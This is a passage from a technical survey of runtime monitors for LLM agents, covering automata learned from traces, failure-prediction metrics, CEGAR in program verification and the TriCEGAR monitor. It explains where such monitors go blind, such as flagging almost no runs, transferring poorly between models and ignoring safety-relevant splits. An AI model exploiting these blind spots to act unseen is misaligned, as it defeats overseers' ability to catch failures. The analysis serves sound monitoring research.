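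Sparse data can make a more detailed automaton predict worse. If the SWE-agent training runs were as long as the held-out ones, they contained about 90,000 steps, or fewer than two on average for each of RPNI's states. When a state has only one recorded visit, add-one smoothing over 24 activities gives the continuation that occurred a probability of 2/25 and each of the others 1/25. Even if the agent always did the same thing again, the log loss at that state would be 3.6 bits per step. On this dataset, the loss is only 2.85 bits per step with plain activity frequencies and 1.07 with the last-activity automaton, which has about 3,600 visits per state.

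The comparison shows the effect of sparse states, but it is not a fair test of RPNI. RPNI relies on examples of sequences that should not occur, and the traces contained none. Without them, its usual rule allows every merge, so it should reduce the whole tree to one state, as the related algorithm EDSM did in the same tests. Instead, the implementation that Cho and colleagues used left most of the tree unmerged and timed out after 120 seconds on most datasets.

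In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave RPNI both positive and negative examples by labelling each unfinished run according to whether it would fail within a set number of steps. RPNI still did worse on three of their four benchmarks than a method that merges histories with similar failure risks, even though that method produced smaller automata.

Alergia automatically adjusts the number of states to the amount of data, because its test for merging nodes becomes stricter as visits accumulate. Huang and colleagues adapted the test to failure risks. At their standard setting, two nodes with n₁ and n₂ visits can merge only if their estimated risks differ by at most 1.36 × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂). This limit falls from 0.27 with 100 visits to each node to 0.027 with 10,000, so nodes with much smaller differences in estimated risk can remain separate.

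But a statistically significant difference isn't necessarily useful. When Cho and colleagues predicted failures from the same kinds of features on both automata, the last-activity version had a higher cross-validated AUROC than Alergia's on eight of nine datasets and tied on the ninth. They attribute this to Alergia's having fewer visits per state, but that doesn't fit the pattern across datasets well, so something else must matter too. On WebArena, Alergia had six times as many states as the last-activity version, but its AUROC was only 0.02 lower. On tau2-bench telecom, it had less than twice as many states, and each still had over a thousand visits on average, but its AUROC was 0.175 lower.

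Using more past activities also had mixed results. On SWE-agent, knowing the last activity reduces uncertainty about the next one from 2.16 to 1.06 bits. Knowing the last two reduces it to 0.80 bits, and knowing the last three reduces it to 0.79. The second-to-last activity therefore helps predict the next one, but when Cho and colleagues used the last two activities to predict failure, the average AUROC fell by 0.021.

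### Coarser and finer activities

The number of states also depends on how finely the designer divides messages into activities. Cho and colleagues compared symbols that record only the sender's role with symbols that also identify the type of message or the tool. For the two coding datasets, the additional detail made almost no difference to failure prediction:

| Dataset | Roles only | With tool-level detail |
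|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 4 symbols, AUROC 0.688 | 9 symbols, AUROC 0.692 |
| SWE-agent | 2 symbols, AUROC 0.663 | 18 symbols, AUROC 0.659 |

The test is limited because its predictions used features based only on how varied each sequence was. If SWE-agent's two roles mostly take turns, the sequence of roles contains little information beyond the length of the run. Length alone gives an AUROC of 0.659 on this dataset, so the tool-level symbols may have added nothing because the features made little use of them. However, a second comparison that used a full set of features on twelve datasets still found a difference of less than 0.05 on SWE-agent.

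In that comparison, finer symbols raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.20 on four datasets, all of which had three or fewer symbols when only roles were recorded. The gain on GUI-Odyssey is not real evidence because its last symbol records whether the task was completed. The other three datasets are the customer-service tasks of tau2-bench, where the tool's name distinguishes looking up an order from changing it. The loss from recording only roles depends on whether the discarded detail is related to failure. Having few symbols is not enough to cause it, since SWE-agent had only two and did not show this loss.

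### Why almost every run replays

An anomaly detector that flags any new transition would almost never raise an alarm if it used the last-activity automaton. On average, the automaton could follow at least 99.7% of each held-out run, and this share distinguished failing runs from passing ones no better than chance (AUROC about 0.50).

The automaton only checks pairs of neighbouring activities. A new run can follow a new path and still replay, as long as each activity has followed the previous one somewhere in the training data. That data also included failed runs, so the automaton accepts the transitions typical of failure too. On tau2-bench, automata built separately from successful and failed runs had the same structure and differed only in their frequencies.

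The automaton rejected all random sequences and at least 99.9% of real sequences with their activities shuffled, so it doesn't accept just anything. It captures which orders of activity are normal for the agent, but a failing agent mostly follows normal orders too.

Cho and colleagues therefore predict failure from what happens along the path. Their features include how often the run visits each state, the length of the messages there, the number of errors and how improbable the transitions are. A classifier trained on past outcomes reached AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.94. It is less clear how much the automaton contributed. On SWE-agent, the same type of classifier scored 0.813 with features from the automaton and 0.793 with ordinary counts and statistics of the activity sequence. The ordinary features did not include message lengths or errors, which could account for the gap.

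### Scoring a monitor when most runs fail

Cho and colleagues also built a monitor that works during a run. It raises an alarm based on the number of different states visited and the cycle rate, which measures how much the run returns to earlier states. On SWE-agent, it reached an F1 score of 0.904, with the alarm coming on average 32% of the way through the run. F1 combines precision P, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall R, the share of failures caught:

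F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The monitor's precision was 85.9% and its recall 95.5%. But 84.3% of the runs failed, so an alarm on every run would have a precision of 84.3%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.914, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge. The published percentages and the sizes of the test sets imply the following counts for three datasets:

| Dataset | Failing runs with an alarm | Passing runs with an alarm | Monitor's F1 | F1 of an alarm on every run |
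|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 322 of 337 | 53 of 63 | 0.904 | 0.914 |
| tau2-bench airline | 76 of 96 | 24 of 64 | 0.776 | 0.750 |
| SWE-smith | 16 of 16 | 84 of 84 | 0.276 | 0.276 |

On SWE-agent, the monitor raised a false alarm on 84% of passing runs, so it was of little use at this setting. It was more selective on the airline tasks, but its F1 there was lower. On tau2-bench retail, runs with an alarm failed slightly less often than average.

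F1 behaves this way because frequent alarms raise the score when failures are common. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that if a classifier's score contains no information, flagging every case maximises F1. If a share b of cases are failures, flagging every case gives an F1 of 2b/(1 + b), which approaches 1 as b does, so an F1 score means little without the failure rate.

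Relying on F1 can also lead a designer to choose the wrong setting. If the SWE-agent monitor raised an alarm only for cycle rates above 0.917, it would catch 131 of the 337 failures and raise false alarms on 6 of the 63 passing runs. An operator could act on those alarms, even though they come later, on average 63% of the way through a run, but the F1 of this setting is only 0.553. AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how common failures are. For the SWE-agent features a quarter of the way through a run, AUROC was 0.66, which indicates a real but modest ability to tell failing runs from passing ones.

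### Too few states to set a threshold

A small automaton may rank runs reasonably well and still be useless for raising alarms. Huang and colleagues gave each state of their automata a failure risk and chose a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 10% of successful runs. On WebArena, none of the automata could raise an alarm. The researchers set the threshold using 136 successful runs, so at most 12 could exceed it, but in every automaton at least 15 had passed through the riskiest state. To stay within the limit, the threshold had to be too high for any state to trigger an alarm.

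The cause was the small number of possible scores. A run's highest risk could take only 3 to 23 different values on these automata, while a neural network trained on the same data gave almost every run its own value. The automata otherwise achieved 90% to 97% of the network's ranking accuracy, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve.

Adding states largely solved the problem on SkillsBench, another of the four benchmarks. With a stricter test for merging, the automata grew from 9–14 states to 80–167. The number that could raise no alarm fell from 13 of 24 to 1, and ranking accuracy changed by less than 0.03. The data could support this many states because about 35,600 recorded steps were available for estimating the risks, an average of more than 200 per state even for the largest automaton.

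### ProbGuard with activities as states

Cho and colleagues compared their failure predictor with ProbGuard. Their datasets had no hand-written predicates, so they used the last activity as the abstract state. They marked the activities most associated with failure as unsafe and scored each run by its highest estimated probability of reaching one of them. On five datasets, ProbGuard's AUROC averaged 0.641, compared with 0.817 for their own features.

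The comparison favoured ProbGuard in one respect, because the researchers tried 20 combinations of settings for each dataset and reported the best result. But they had removed the method's main source of information, since an activity such as "commit" doesn't show whether the tests have passed. They also asked ProbGuard to predict whether a task would fail, although it was designed to predict violations of a specific safety rule. ProbGuard based its prediction on one number calculated from the transition probabilities, while the other method gave a trained classifier many features, including message lengths and error rates.

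Cho and colleagues suggest that ProbGuard had too few visits per state for reliable estimates, but that can't explain the gap, because both methods had one state per activity and the same training runs. The score is a more likely cause. A long run visits most of the common activities, so its highest risk will often be the same whether it succeeds or fails.

The result still shows that tool names alone are a poor substitute for writing predicates in ProbGuard, and that a monitor with the same states can do much better by also using what happens in each state. It does not show how either method would compare with using good predicates.

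### Monitors trained only on healthy runs

A monitor can also keep information about earlier steps without sorting them into a fixed number of states. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes each step by at least 43 numbers, which cover the text, the model's uncertainty about its words and the action taken. A small neural network with an internal memory that carries over between steps learns from healthy runs to predict the next step's numbers. The monitor adds up unusually large prediction errors and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold that only 5% of healthy runs should exceed.

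The August 2026 abstract of *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* presents a 71% detection rate at this false-alarm budget as a result on 2,823 agent runs. According to the full text, the figure comes from a simulator that generated the numbers directly, without a language model. Dubey states that no claims about deployment are based on it. On long research tasks with deliberately introduced faults, the monitor detected 57% of failures in real runs by a Qwen agent and 38% in those by a Gemini agent. On AFTraj-2K, a collection of runs from another research group, it detected only 4.8%.

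Memory helped most when a run continued for a long time after the fault. Dubey compared the network with a method that looks only at how far the current step is from a typical healthy one. Across 1,002 runs with introduced faults, the network's detection rate was higher by

- 9 percentage points when at most three steps followed the fault;
- 14 points when four to eight steps followed;
- 40 points when nine or more followed.

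The same pattern explains the poor result on AFTraj-2K. When at least nine steps followed the fault, the network detected 51% of failures and the memoryless method detected 17%. But only 7% of the failures had that many steps after the fault, and 61% of the runs ended within three steps of the fault. A designer should therefore check how long runs usually continue after a fault before adding memory to a monitor.

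The monitor also needed separate calibration for each deployment. After calibration on a Qwen model, it performed at chance on a Llama model with the same tasks and tools (AUROC 0.527) and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. When Dubey recalibrated it on healthy Llama runs, the AUROC rose to 0.885.

The coarser states of Cho and colleagues transferred better. On tau2-bench, a failure predictor trained on one language model's runs had an average AUROC of 0.877 on that model's runs and 0.786 on another model's. The tasks and methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but tool names probably vary less between models than wording and timing do. Whether an automaton can replay another model's runs is weaker evidence of transfer, because it replays failing runs just as easily.

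Some checks need no training data. Dubey wrote one that recalculates an agent's stated total from its tool results and another that confirms the agent made every required call. On the same runs, the first check caught 60% of failures and the two together caught 96%, with no false alarms on 63 healthy runs. The trained monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms. Dubey designed the checks after looking at failures in these runs, but on 120 later runs the two together still caught 93% of failures, with no false alarms on 64 healthy runs.

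Like predicates, these checks return a yes or no for the trace. They need no estimated probabilities, so adding another check doesn't reduce the data available for each estimate. But someone has to know in advance what to check for.

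## Counterexample-guided refinement in program verification

Engineers chose predicates for program verification before anyone monitored AI agents. To prove that a program never reaches an error, they check every path through its abstract states. If the abstraction is too coarse, a correct program appears to contain an error. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) automatically uses each apparent error to find and split an abstract state that combines cases the proof must keep apart.

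### From hand-written to automatic predicates

Graf and Saidi introduced predicate abstraction for programs in 1997. The user wrote the predicates, and the theorem prover PVS built the abstract model. For each abstract state and each possible step from it, PVS tried to prove that a predicate would always be true afterwards, or always false. If it could prove neither, the model allowed both values, so a failed proof could make the model less precise but could not hide an error.

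One of their examples was the alternating bit protocol, which sends messages over an unreliable connection. They wanted to prove that the receiver always has every message sent so far, except perhaps the latest. They used the conditions in the protocol's code as predicates and obtained a model with five abstract states after 34 proof attempts, which took 68 seconds. The model was too coarse to prove the property. Adding a predicate that compared the message in transit with the list of sent messages made it precise enough, but they had to think of that predicate themselves.

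CEGAR automates this last step. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* (2011) traces the idea to Kurshan's work in the early 1990s. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, automated it for hardware designs. Researchers at Microsoft independently did the same for C programs with a tool called SLAM. BLAST, a later tool from the University of California, Berkeley, made the process more efficient.

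The full account of the hardware method, *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (2003), includes a test on a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 350 variables. Two existing tools could not verify the design. The new method removed 144 of the variables from the model, needed only three refinements and found a subtle error.

### Existential abstraction

Clarke and colleagues build the abstract model by a rule called existential abstraction. Write c → c′ if the real system can move from concrete state c to c′ in one step. The abstract model has a step from a to a′ if

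there are concrete states c and c′ with α(c) = a, α(c′) = a′ and c → c′.

One such pair is enough, even if no other state in a has a step into a′. Similarly, an abstract state is a starting state if it contains at least one concrete starting state.

Every path of the real system therefore has a counterpart in the abstract model. If the system can go from c₀ to c₁ to c₂, the model can go from α(c₀) to α(c₁) to α(c₂). So if the model cannot reach an error, neither can the system, provided that α never groups an error state with a harmless one.

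The reverse does not hold, because an abstract path can enter a group at one concrete state and leave it from another. If the real system cannot get from the entry state to the exit state, it cannot follow the path, and the apparent error is a spurious counterexample. A monitor's false alarm is different because it concerns a run that actually took place.

When predicates define the groups, a solver can work out the abstract steps. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (Rümmer, 2025) describes using one query for each pair of abstract states to check whether some concrete state matching the first list of answers can step to one matching the second. With k predicates there are up to 4ᵏ pairs, so ten predicates can require over a million queries.

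### The refinement loop

CEGAR repeats the following steps:

1. Start with a coarse abstraction that at least separates error states from the rest.
2. Build the abstract model and search for a path a₁, a₂, …, aₘ from a starting state to an error. If there is none, the system is safe.
3. Replay the path on the real system. Let S₁ be the concrete starting states in a₁. For each later position, let Sᵢ₊₁ be the concrete states in aᵢ₊₁ that the system can reach in one step from Sᵢ.
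4. If none of these sets is empty, the system can follow the path, so the error is real. Report it and stop.
5. Otherwise, find the first empty set, Sᵢ₊₁. The replay has failed in aᵢ. Split aᵢ, and return to step 2.

The replay tracks whole sets of concrete states, so it covers every way in which the system might follow the abstract path. When it fails in aᵢ, the concrete states in that group are of three kinds:

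- **reached** states, which are those in Sᵢ and have no step into aᵢ₊₁;
- **error-causing** states, which do have a step into aᵢ₊₁ but which the replay did not reach;
- **irrelevant** states, which are neither.

At least one state is always error-causing, because otherwise the model would have no step from aᵢ to aᵢ₊₁. The split must put the reached and error-causing states in different groups, and the irrelevant states can go in either. Sometimes a variant of the path remains, and a later round has to remove it by splitting an earlier state on the path.

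The starting abstraction affects how many rounds of refinement are needed. Clarke and colleagues take their first predicates from the property and from the conditions in the system's description. In one example, two variables x and y can each be 0, 1 or 2, and the relevant conditions are x = y, x < y and y = 2. These conditions divide the nine combinations into five groups.

### A retry counter

Suppose a program counts retries in a variable n, which starts at 0, counts up to 3, then returns to 0 and repeats. If n were ever 4, the next value would be 5, which is an error. But n never reaches 4, so the program is safe.

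With the single predicate "n = 5", there are two abstract states, {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} and {5}. The model has a step from the first group to the error because 4 leads to 5. It therefore contains the path

{0, 1, 2, 3, 4} → {5}.

The replay starts with S₁ = {0}. From 0 the program can only move to 1, so S₂ is empty and the replay fails in {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}. Here 0 is the reached state, 4 is the error-causing state, and 1, 2 and 3 are irrelevant.

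If the irrelevant values stay grouped with 0, the new groups are {0, 1, 2, 3} and {4}. Every step from a value in {0, 1, 2, 3} stays in that group, so the model can no longer reach 4 or 5, and the proof is complete.

If the irrelevant values stay with 4 instead, the group {1, 2, 3, 4} still contains both a value that the program reaches and the one that causes the error. The model now has a longer spurious path. If each later split again separates only the reached value, the proof takes four rounds:

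| Group to split | New groups | Next spurious path |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} | {0} and {1, 2, 3, 4} | {0} → {1, 2, 3, 4} → {5} |
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | {1} and {2, 3, 4} | {0} → {1} → {2, 3, 4} → {5} |
| {2, 3, 4} | {2} and {3, 4} | {0} → {1} → {2} → {3, 4} → {5} |
| {3, 4} | {3} and {4} | none |

By then, every value has its own group, so the abstraction no longer reduces the number of states. If the counter ran from 0 to 999 and the value 1,000 led to the error, this rule would need 1,000 splits, although one well-chosen split would be enough.

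The values 1, 2 and 3 are irrelevant only to the first replay, which stopped after 0. The program reaches all three later. Clarke and colleagues' standard rule groups irrelevant states with the error-causing ones, which is the worse choice for this counter. They report that the rule works well in practice but note that a designer could do the opposite.

The opposite rule, which separates only the error-causing value each time, can be just as slow. Suppose a different program stays at 0 forever, while the unreachable values 1, 2, 3 and 4 would lead one after another to the error at 5. The rule separates 4, then 3, then 2, then 1, which again takes four rounds. Separating {0} from {1, 2, 3, 4} completes the proof in one round.

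Both programs need only one split under a broader definition of the reached and error-causing states. Tian and Duan (2011), in *Detecting Spurious Counterexamples Efficiently in Abstract Model Checking*, count a state as reached if the system can get to it without leaving the group in which the replay fails. They extend the error-causing states backwards in the same way. The reached values become 0 to 3 for the retry counter, and the error-causing values become 1 to 4 for the program that stays at 0. This definition helps only if no state is in both sets, and finding the sets takes more computation than looking one step ahead.

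### Why the smallest split is hard to find

A natural aim is to create as few new groups as possible, to keep the abstract model small. With one variable, as in the retry counter, two groups are always enough to separate the reached states from the error-causing ones. Finding the fewest groups becomes hard with several variables, because Clarke and colleagues' abstraction groups the values of each variable, or small set of related variables, independently of the others.

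Take an abstract state in which x can be 1 to 4 and y can be 1 or 2. A dash marks an irrelevant combination:

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 1 | reached | – | error-causing | error-causing |
| y = 2 | – | reached | – | error-causing |

Two values of x can share a group if no row has "reached" for one and "error-causing" for the other. The only pairs that meet this condition are 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. Grouping 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 gives two groups. Grouping 2 with 3 first leaves 1 and 4 in separate groups, for a total of three, so a permitted early choice can rule out the grouping with the fewest groups.

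In general, the task is to divide the values into as few groups as possible so that every pair within a group is compatible. If we draw the values as points and connect compatible pairs, the task becomes partitioning a graph into the fewest cliques, sets of points that are all connected to one another. Clarke and colleagues show how to turn any graph into a table of this kind, so a fast method for finding the smallest split would also solve this partitioning problem. The problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Finding the smallest split is therefore NP-hard, and they argue that even a close approximation probably can't be found quickly.

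The irrelevant combinations make the coarsest split hard to find. Without them, two values of x can share a group only if their columns are identical, so there is exactly one coarsest split and an algorithm can find it quickly. The standard rule therefore treats irrelevant states as if they were error-causing. In the table, this rule would give three groups of x values instead of two.

Tian and Duan (2010), in *Making Abstraction Refinement Efficient in Model Checking*, review alternatives for a related method that refines a model by restoring omitted variables. Integer programming finds the smallest adequate set of variables but is slow on large problems. Decision-tree learning is faster but may restore more variables than necessary. They propose adding a new variable that labels each concrete state as reached, error-causing or neither. This avoids the hard search for a set of variables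 to restore, because the existing variables no longer have to separate the states.

A small split is not always useful. Both ways of splitting the retry counter's first group produce two new groups, but one completes the proof while the other leads to a long series of refinements.

### Deriving predicates from a failed replay

Programs usually have too many states to list, so a software checker uses a new predicate to split an abstract state. The simplest place to look for one is the program's text. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* gives the example of a program that acquires a lock if x > 0 and later releases it, also if x > 0. A program must never release a lock it does not hold. An abstraction that records only whether the lock is held allows a path that skips the acquisition but performs the release.

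SLAM converts this path into a formula that is true only for inputs that would make the program follow it. No such input exists, because x would have to be both positive and not positive. SLAM takes the predicate "x > 0" from the proof of this contradiction and adds it to the abstraction. The new model keeps the two decisions consistent, and verification succeeds.

But the necessary predicate may not appear in the program's text. Rümmer considers a loop that computes Fibonacci numbers, where the goal is to prove that the result is never negative. The variable a holds the current number and b holds the next one. Knowing that a ≥ 0 is not enough, because a negative b would become the next value of a. The proof also needs a fact such as b ≥ 0, which the program never tests.

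Craig interpolation, a technique from logic, can find such facts. Jhala and Majumdar (2009) describe how to cut the formula for a failed path into two parts, one for the steps before a chosen point and one for the steps after it. Together the two parts are contradictory. An interpolant is a statement that

- follows from the first part;
- contradicts the second part;
- mentions only variables that the two parts share.

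It thus expresses something true at the cut that explains why the rest of the path is impossible.

For the retry counter, let n₀ and n₁ be the values before and after the first step. Cutting the spurious path at its start gives

- first part: n₀ = 0;
- second part: the program can step from n₀ to n₁, and n₁ = 5.

The statement n₀ ≤ 3 is an interpolant because it follows from n₀ = 0, contradicts the second part (since only 4 leads to 5), and mentions only n₀. Dropping the subscript gives the predicate "n ≤ 3", which splits {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} into {0, 1, 2, 3} and {4}.

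But n₀ = 0 is an interpolant too, and it produces the bad split. Interpolation guarantees only that a predicate explains why one path fails, so the predicate may not explain the failure of all such paths. Rümmer notes that solvers extract interpolants from proofs, which tend to use only necessary facts. Irrelevant details therefore often drop out, but the result still depends on which proof the solver finds.

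For a longer path, the solver produces one interpolant at each position, and each interpolant combined with the next step implies the following interpolant. Adding them all as predicates removes every abstract path of that length to the error, though longer or shorter ones may remain. If the retry counter's interpolants are "n = 0" at the first position and "n = 1" at the second, a path through {2, 3, 4} remains. If both are "n ≤ 3", no path of any length remains, because every step from a value of at most 3 leads to another value of at most 3.

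### Counterexamples that loop

Some properties require that something eventually happens, so a counterexample to one of them has to go on forever. Clarke and colleagues use the example of a traffic light that changes from red to green to yellow and back to red, and the property that the light always returns to red. If the abstraction merges green and yellow into one state, "go", the model has a step from "go" to itself, because green leads to yellow. The model therefore contains a path that starts at red and then stays in "go" forever.

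As with a loop detector, a repeated abstract state may or may not indicate a real loop, but a verifier can find out by replaying the abstract loop several times. If the smallest abstract state in the loop contains m concrete states, m + 1 rounds are enough. A replay that completes them visits that abstract state m + 1 times, so it must reach the same concrete state at least twice, and the steps between those two visits form a real loop. If the replay fails, the abstract loop does not correspond to a real one, since the system could follow a real loop for any number of rounds.

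The state "go" contains both green and yellow, and the path to replay is red, go, go, go. The real light goes from red to green to yellow and back to red, so the replay fails at the second "go", where the light is yellow and can only turn red. Yellow is the reached state and green is the error-causing one. Splitting them into separate states removes the spurious loop.

The limit of m + 1 rounds avoids a lot of unnecessary work because one abstract loop can contain several real loops of different lengths. The sets in the replay may not start to repeat until the number of rounds reaches the least common multiple of those lengths. With loops of 2, 3, 5 and 7 rounds, that would be 210 rounds. The limit applies only if the smallest abstract state in the loop is finite, which may not be true for software.

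Tian and Duan (2011) propose avoiding the repeated rounds by checking each abstract state only against its neighbours on the path. This check can accept a spurious path as real. Suppose the system's only steps are a → b₁, b₁ → c₁, b₂ → c₂ and c₂ → d, and the abstraction merges b₁ with b₂ and c₁ with c₂. Both merged states pass the check, because b₁ connects a to the c group and c₂ connects the b group to d. But a system that starts at a gets stuck at c₁ and never reaches d. A reliable replay has to track which concrete states it has reached.

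### Device drivers and other C programs

Microsoft used SLAM to check Windows device drivers, the programs that connect hardware to the operating system. The resulting tool, Static Driver Verifier, checks whether a driver's source code follows rules such as the one about locks. The developers applied version 2.0 to drivers for Windows 7 after all other tools had been used, and it found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers.

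Its results differed between two ways of writing drivers, the older Windows Driver Model and the newer Windows Driver Framework:

| | Driver Model | Driver Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Reported defects that were real | 90% | 98% |
| Checks without a result | 3.5% | 0.04% |

The replay is supposed to remove false alarms. The remaining 2% to 10% probably occur because the tool analyses each driver together with a simplified, hand-written model of Windows. A path can be possible in that model even if the real operating system never allows it.

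In another test, the developers checked 100 drivers against 80 rules each. The 8,000 checks took about 30 hours on an eight-core machine, with a limit of 20 minutes per check, and over 97% gave a definite answer. The largest driver had about 30,000 lines of code. SLAM cannot handle programs with hundreds of thousands of lines.

BLAST reduces the work by using different predicates in different parts of a program. *Lazy Abstraction* (Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues, 2002) introduced this approach, which refines the model only where a proof requires more detail. *The software model checker BLAST* (Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues, 2007) combines it with interpolation, so that a predicate derived for one point in the program does not increase the number of abstract states everywhere else. BLAST has verified programs of up to 50,000 lines.

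Beyer and colleagues also used BLAST to remove unnecessary runtime checks from C programs. Another tool had inserted a check wherever it could not prove that a memory access was safe. If BLAST proved that a check could never fail, the programmer could delete it. If BLAST found an input that made the check fail, that was a possible bug. If BLAST ran out of time, the check stayed.

### When refinement does not end

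Refinement always ends for a finite system because each split adds at least one group, and there cannot be more groups than concrete states. The retry counter has six values and starts with two groups, so at most four splits are possible, the number the poor choice required.

If a program's values are unlimited, refinement may keep splitting states forever. Suppose the counter keeps increasing instead of returning to 0, and a value of −1 would cause an error. The predicate "n ≥ 0" completes the proof at once. If the solver instead produces "n = 0", then "n = 1", then "n = 2" and so on, each predicate removes one spurious path but leaves a longer one, so the loop never finishes.

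Better predicates can avoid this in some cases but not in general. Beyer and colleagues note that the underlying problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can give a correct answer for every program. A user who stops the loop early has neither a proof nor a confirmed error, and the latest abstract path is only a possible violation, as in any analysis that can raise false alarms.

Some infinite systems have short proofs. In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems*, König, Rensink and colleagues (2025) represent lists as graphs in which the last element has an end mark. They wanted to prove that appending never produces an element with both an end mark and a successor. The first counterexample was real, because they had forgotten to exclude initial lists whose last element had two end marks. After they corrected this, the next counterexample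 was spurious, and one refinement was enough to prove the property for lists of any length.

### What the method requires

Every stage of CEGAR depends on a solver that can check conditions on large or infinite sets of states. When the solver fails to prove that an abstract step is impossible, the checker can keep the step and remain correct, but this produces more spurious paths. If the solver fails often, the loop makes little progress. König and colleagues could analyse only very small examples, mainly because their solver was too slow at deciding whether one condition implied another. SLAM is similarly limited on properties that depend on linked data structures.

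The solver also needs a transition relation, a description of which steps the system can take from any state. For a chip, this comes from the design, and for a C program, it comes from the source code. Anything outside the program needs a description too. SLAM's developers wrote simplified versions of the Windows functions that drivers call, and many of these versions just return either success or failure. Such a description may safely allow results that never occur, but if it omits one that does, the proof may miss an error.

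The relation has to cover states that the system never visits. In the retry counter, the spurious path and the split that removes it both depend on what would happen if n were 4. Any number of recorded runs would contain only the values 0 to 3, so they could not show what would happen at 4. *TriCEGAR*, which adapts the method to AI agents, has to work from recorded runs.

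## TriCEGAR: learning and refining a state space from traces

Koohestani and colleagues presented TriCEGAR in January 2026 as the successor to AgentGuard, a monitor whose users had to define the abstract states by hand. The TriCEGAR prototype learns these states from traces but does not yet refine them.

### States defined by hand

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a proof-of-concept monitor that learns a model of an agent while the agent works. The monitor turns each tool call into a transition between abstract states and continually updates its estimates of the transition probabilities. Storm, an existing model checker, then calculates figures such as the probability of success. The developer lists the states, actions and properties in a configuration file and adds a line of code that reports each transition.

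The example is RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs with 14 tools. Its states are "understand the bug", "collect information", "try to fix the bug", and two final states for success and failure. AgentGuard can estimate how many more cycles the agent will need, and Koohestani suggests treating a very high estimate as a sign of a loop. But the estimate depends only on the current state, so an agent on its tenth attempt at a fix gets the same estimate as one on its first.

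A developer could add a state for repeated attempts, but only after thinking of the problem. Koohestani lists the hand-written state space as a limitation. The TriCEGAR paper adds that hand-written rules take a lot of work, break when the agent changes and are hard to reuse for other agents.

### Markov decision processes

Both monitors model the agent as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has

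- a set of states S;
- a set of actions A, which here are the tools;
- a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.

An MDP can also have rewards, such as +3 for each newly passing test, but TriCEGAR does not need them. Unlike a Markov chain, an MDP does not specify how likely each action is to be chosen, so the probability of success depends on the policy, the rule for choosing actions. Across all policies, P_max(success) is the highest probability of success and P_min(failure) is the lowest probability of failure.

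The TriCEGAR prototype calculates these two figures and can warn when P_min(failure) exceeds a threshold. Koohestani and colleagues describe such bounds as conservative risk indicators, but both of these are best cases. Suppose an agent has untested changes. If it commits them immediately, it fails 50% of the time, and if it tests them first, it fails 5% of the time. P_min(failure) is 5%. If the agent actually commits without testing in 80% of such cases, its failure rate is

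0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.41.

A monitor with a threshold of 20% would raise no alarm. ProbGuard's Markov chain would estimate the 41%, because it accounts for the agent's usual choices. P_max(failure), which is 50% here, would at least indicate the danger. P_min(failure) becomes high only when no choice of tools is likely to prevent failure, which may be too late for a useful warning.

### Learning a predicate tree

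TriCEGAR maintains three linked structures:

- **A predicate tree** is the abstraction function. Each internal node asks a yes-or-no question about the concrete state, and the answer determines which branch to follow. Each leaf is an abstract state.
- **A store of observed prefixes** holds the beginnings of all recorded abstract traces, with links to the concrete records. The monitor can use it to check whether any run has followed a given path.
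- **An MDP** has one state for each leaf. Its probabilities are plain frequencies, P(s, a, s′) = C(s, a, s′) / C(s, a), where C counts how often each combination occurs in the traces.

A tree needs far fewer states than a list of predicates because it tests each predicate only where the result is useful. A tree with ten internal nodes has 11 leaves, whereas a list of ten predicates can produce up to 1,024 abstract states.

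The prototype can test whether a number exceeds a threshold, whether a flag is true, and whether a collection is empty or larger than a certain size. The thresholds come from values in the traces. Koohestani and colleagues plan to add tests of what text means, but without them the prototype could not detect from the text of an edit that the changes in run C are only cosmetic. It could separate C from the refactor in run D if the developer recorded the number of different files edited. TriCEGAR reduces the manual work, but developers still have to choose which variables to record.

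The tree-building procedure also uses each variable at most once on any branch. After splitting on whether more than three tests fail, it cannot split the same branch on whether any test fails. The tree therefore cannot separate zero, one to three, and more than three failures using the number of failing tests alone.

### Choosing a question by the next action

To choose a question, TriCEGAR measures how much the answer helps predict the agent's next action. It starts with the entropy of the next action in a group B of concrete states:

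H(B) = −Σ pₐ log₂ pₐ,

where pₐ is the share of states in B from which the agent took action a. Entropy is zero if the next action is always the same and 1 bit if two actions are equally common. A question that splits B into B₁ and B₀ has the information gain

IG = H(B) − (|B₁|/|B|) H(B₁) − (|B₀|/|B|) H(B₀).

Suppose that B contains 100 states, and the question is "have the tests passed?":

| Group | Next action: test | Next action: commit | Entropy |
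|---|---|---|---|
| All states | 50 | 50 | 1 bit |
| Tests have passed | 5 | 45 | 0.469 bits |
| Tests have not passed | 45 | 5 | 0.469 bits |

The average entropy after the split is 0.469 bits, so the gain is 0.531. If the question "has the agent taken more than 20 steps?" divided the states into two groups of 50, each with next actions split 30 to 20, the gain would be 0.029, so TriCEGAR would choose the question about the tests. It then repeats the procedure in each group and stops when no question's gain exceeds a set minimum.

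This criterion doesn't require anyone to label runs as good or bad, because every trace records the next action. But a question can be essential for safety without helping to predict the next action. Suppose 100 states precede a possible deployment, and the target is a test server in half of them and the live website in the other half. In each half, the agent deploys 40 times and runs more tests 10 times. The entropy of the next action is 0.722 bits both before and after a split by target, so the gain is zero and TriCEGAR never chooses that split.

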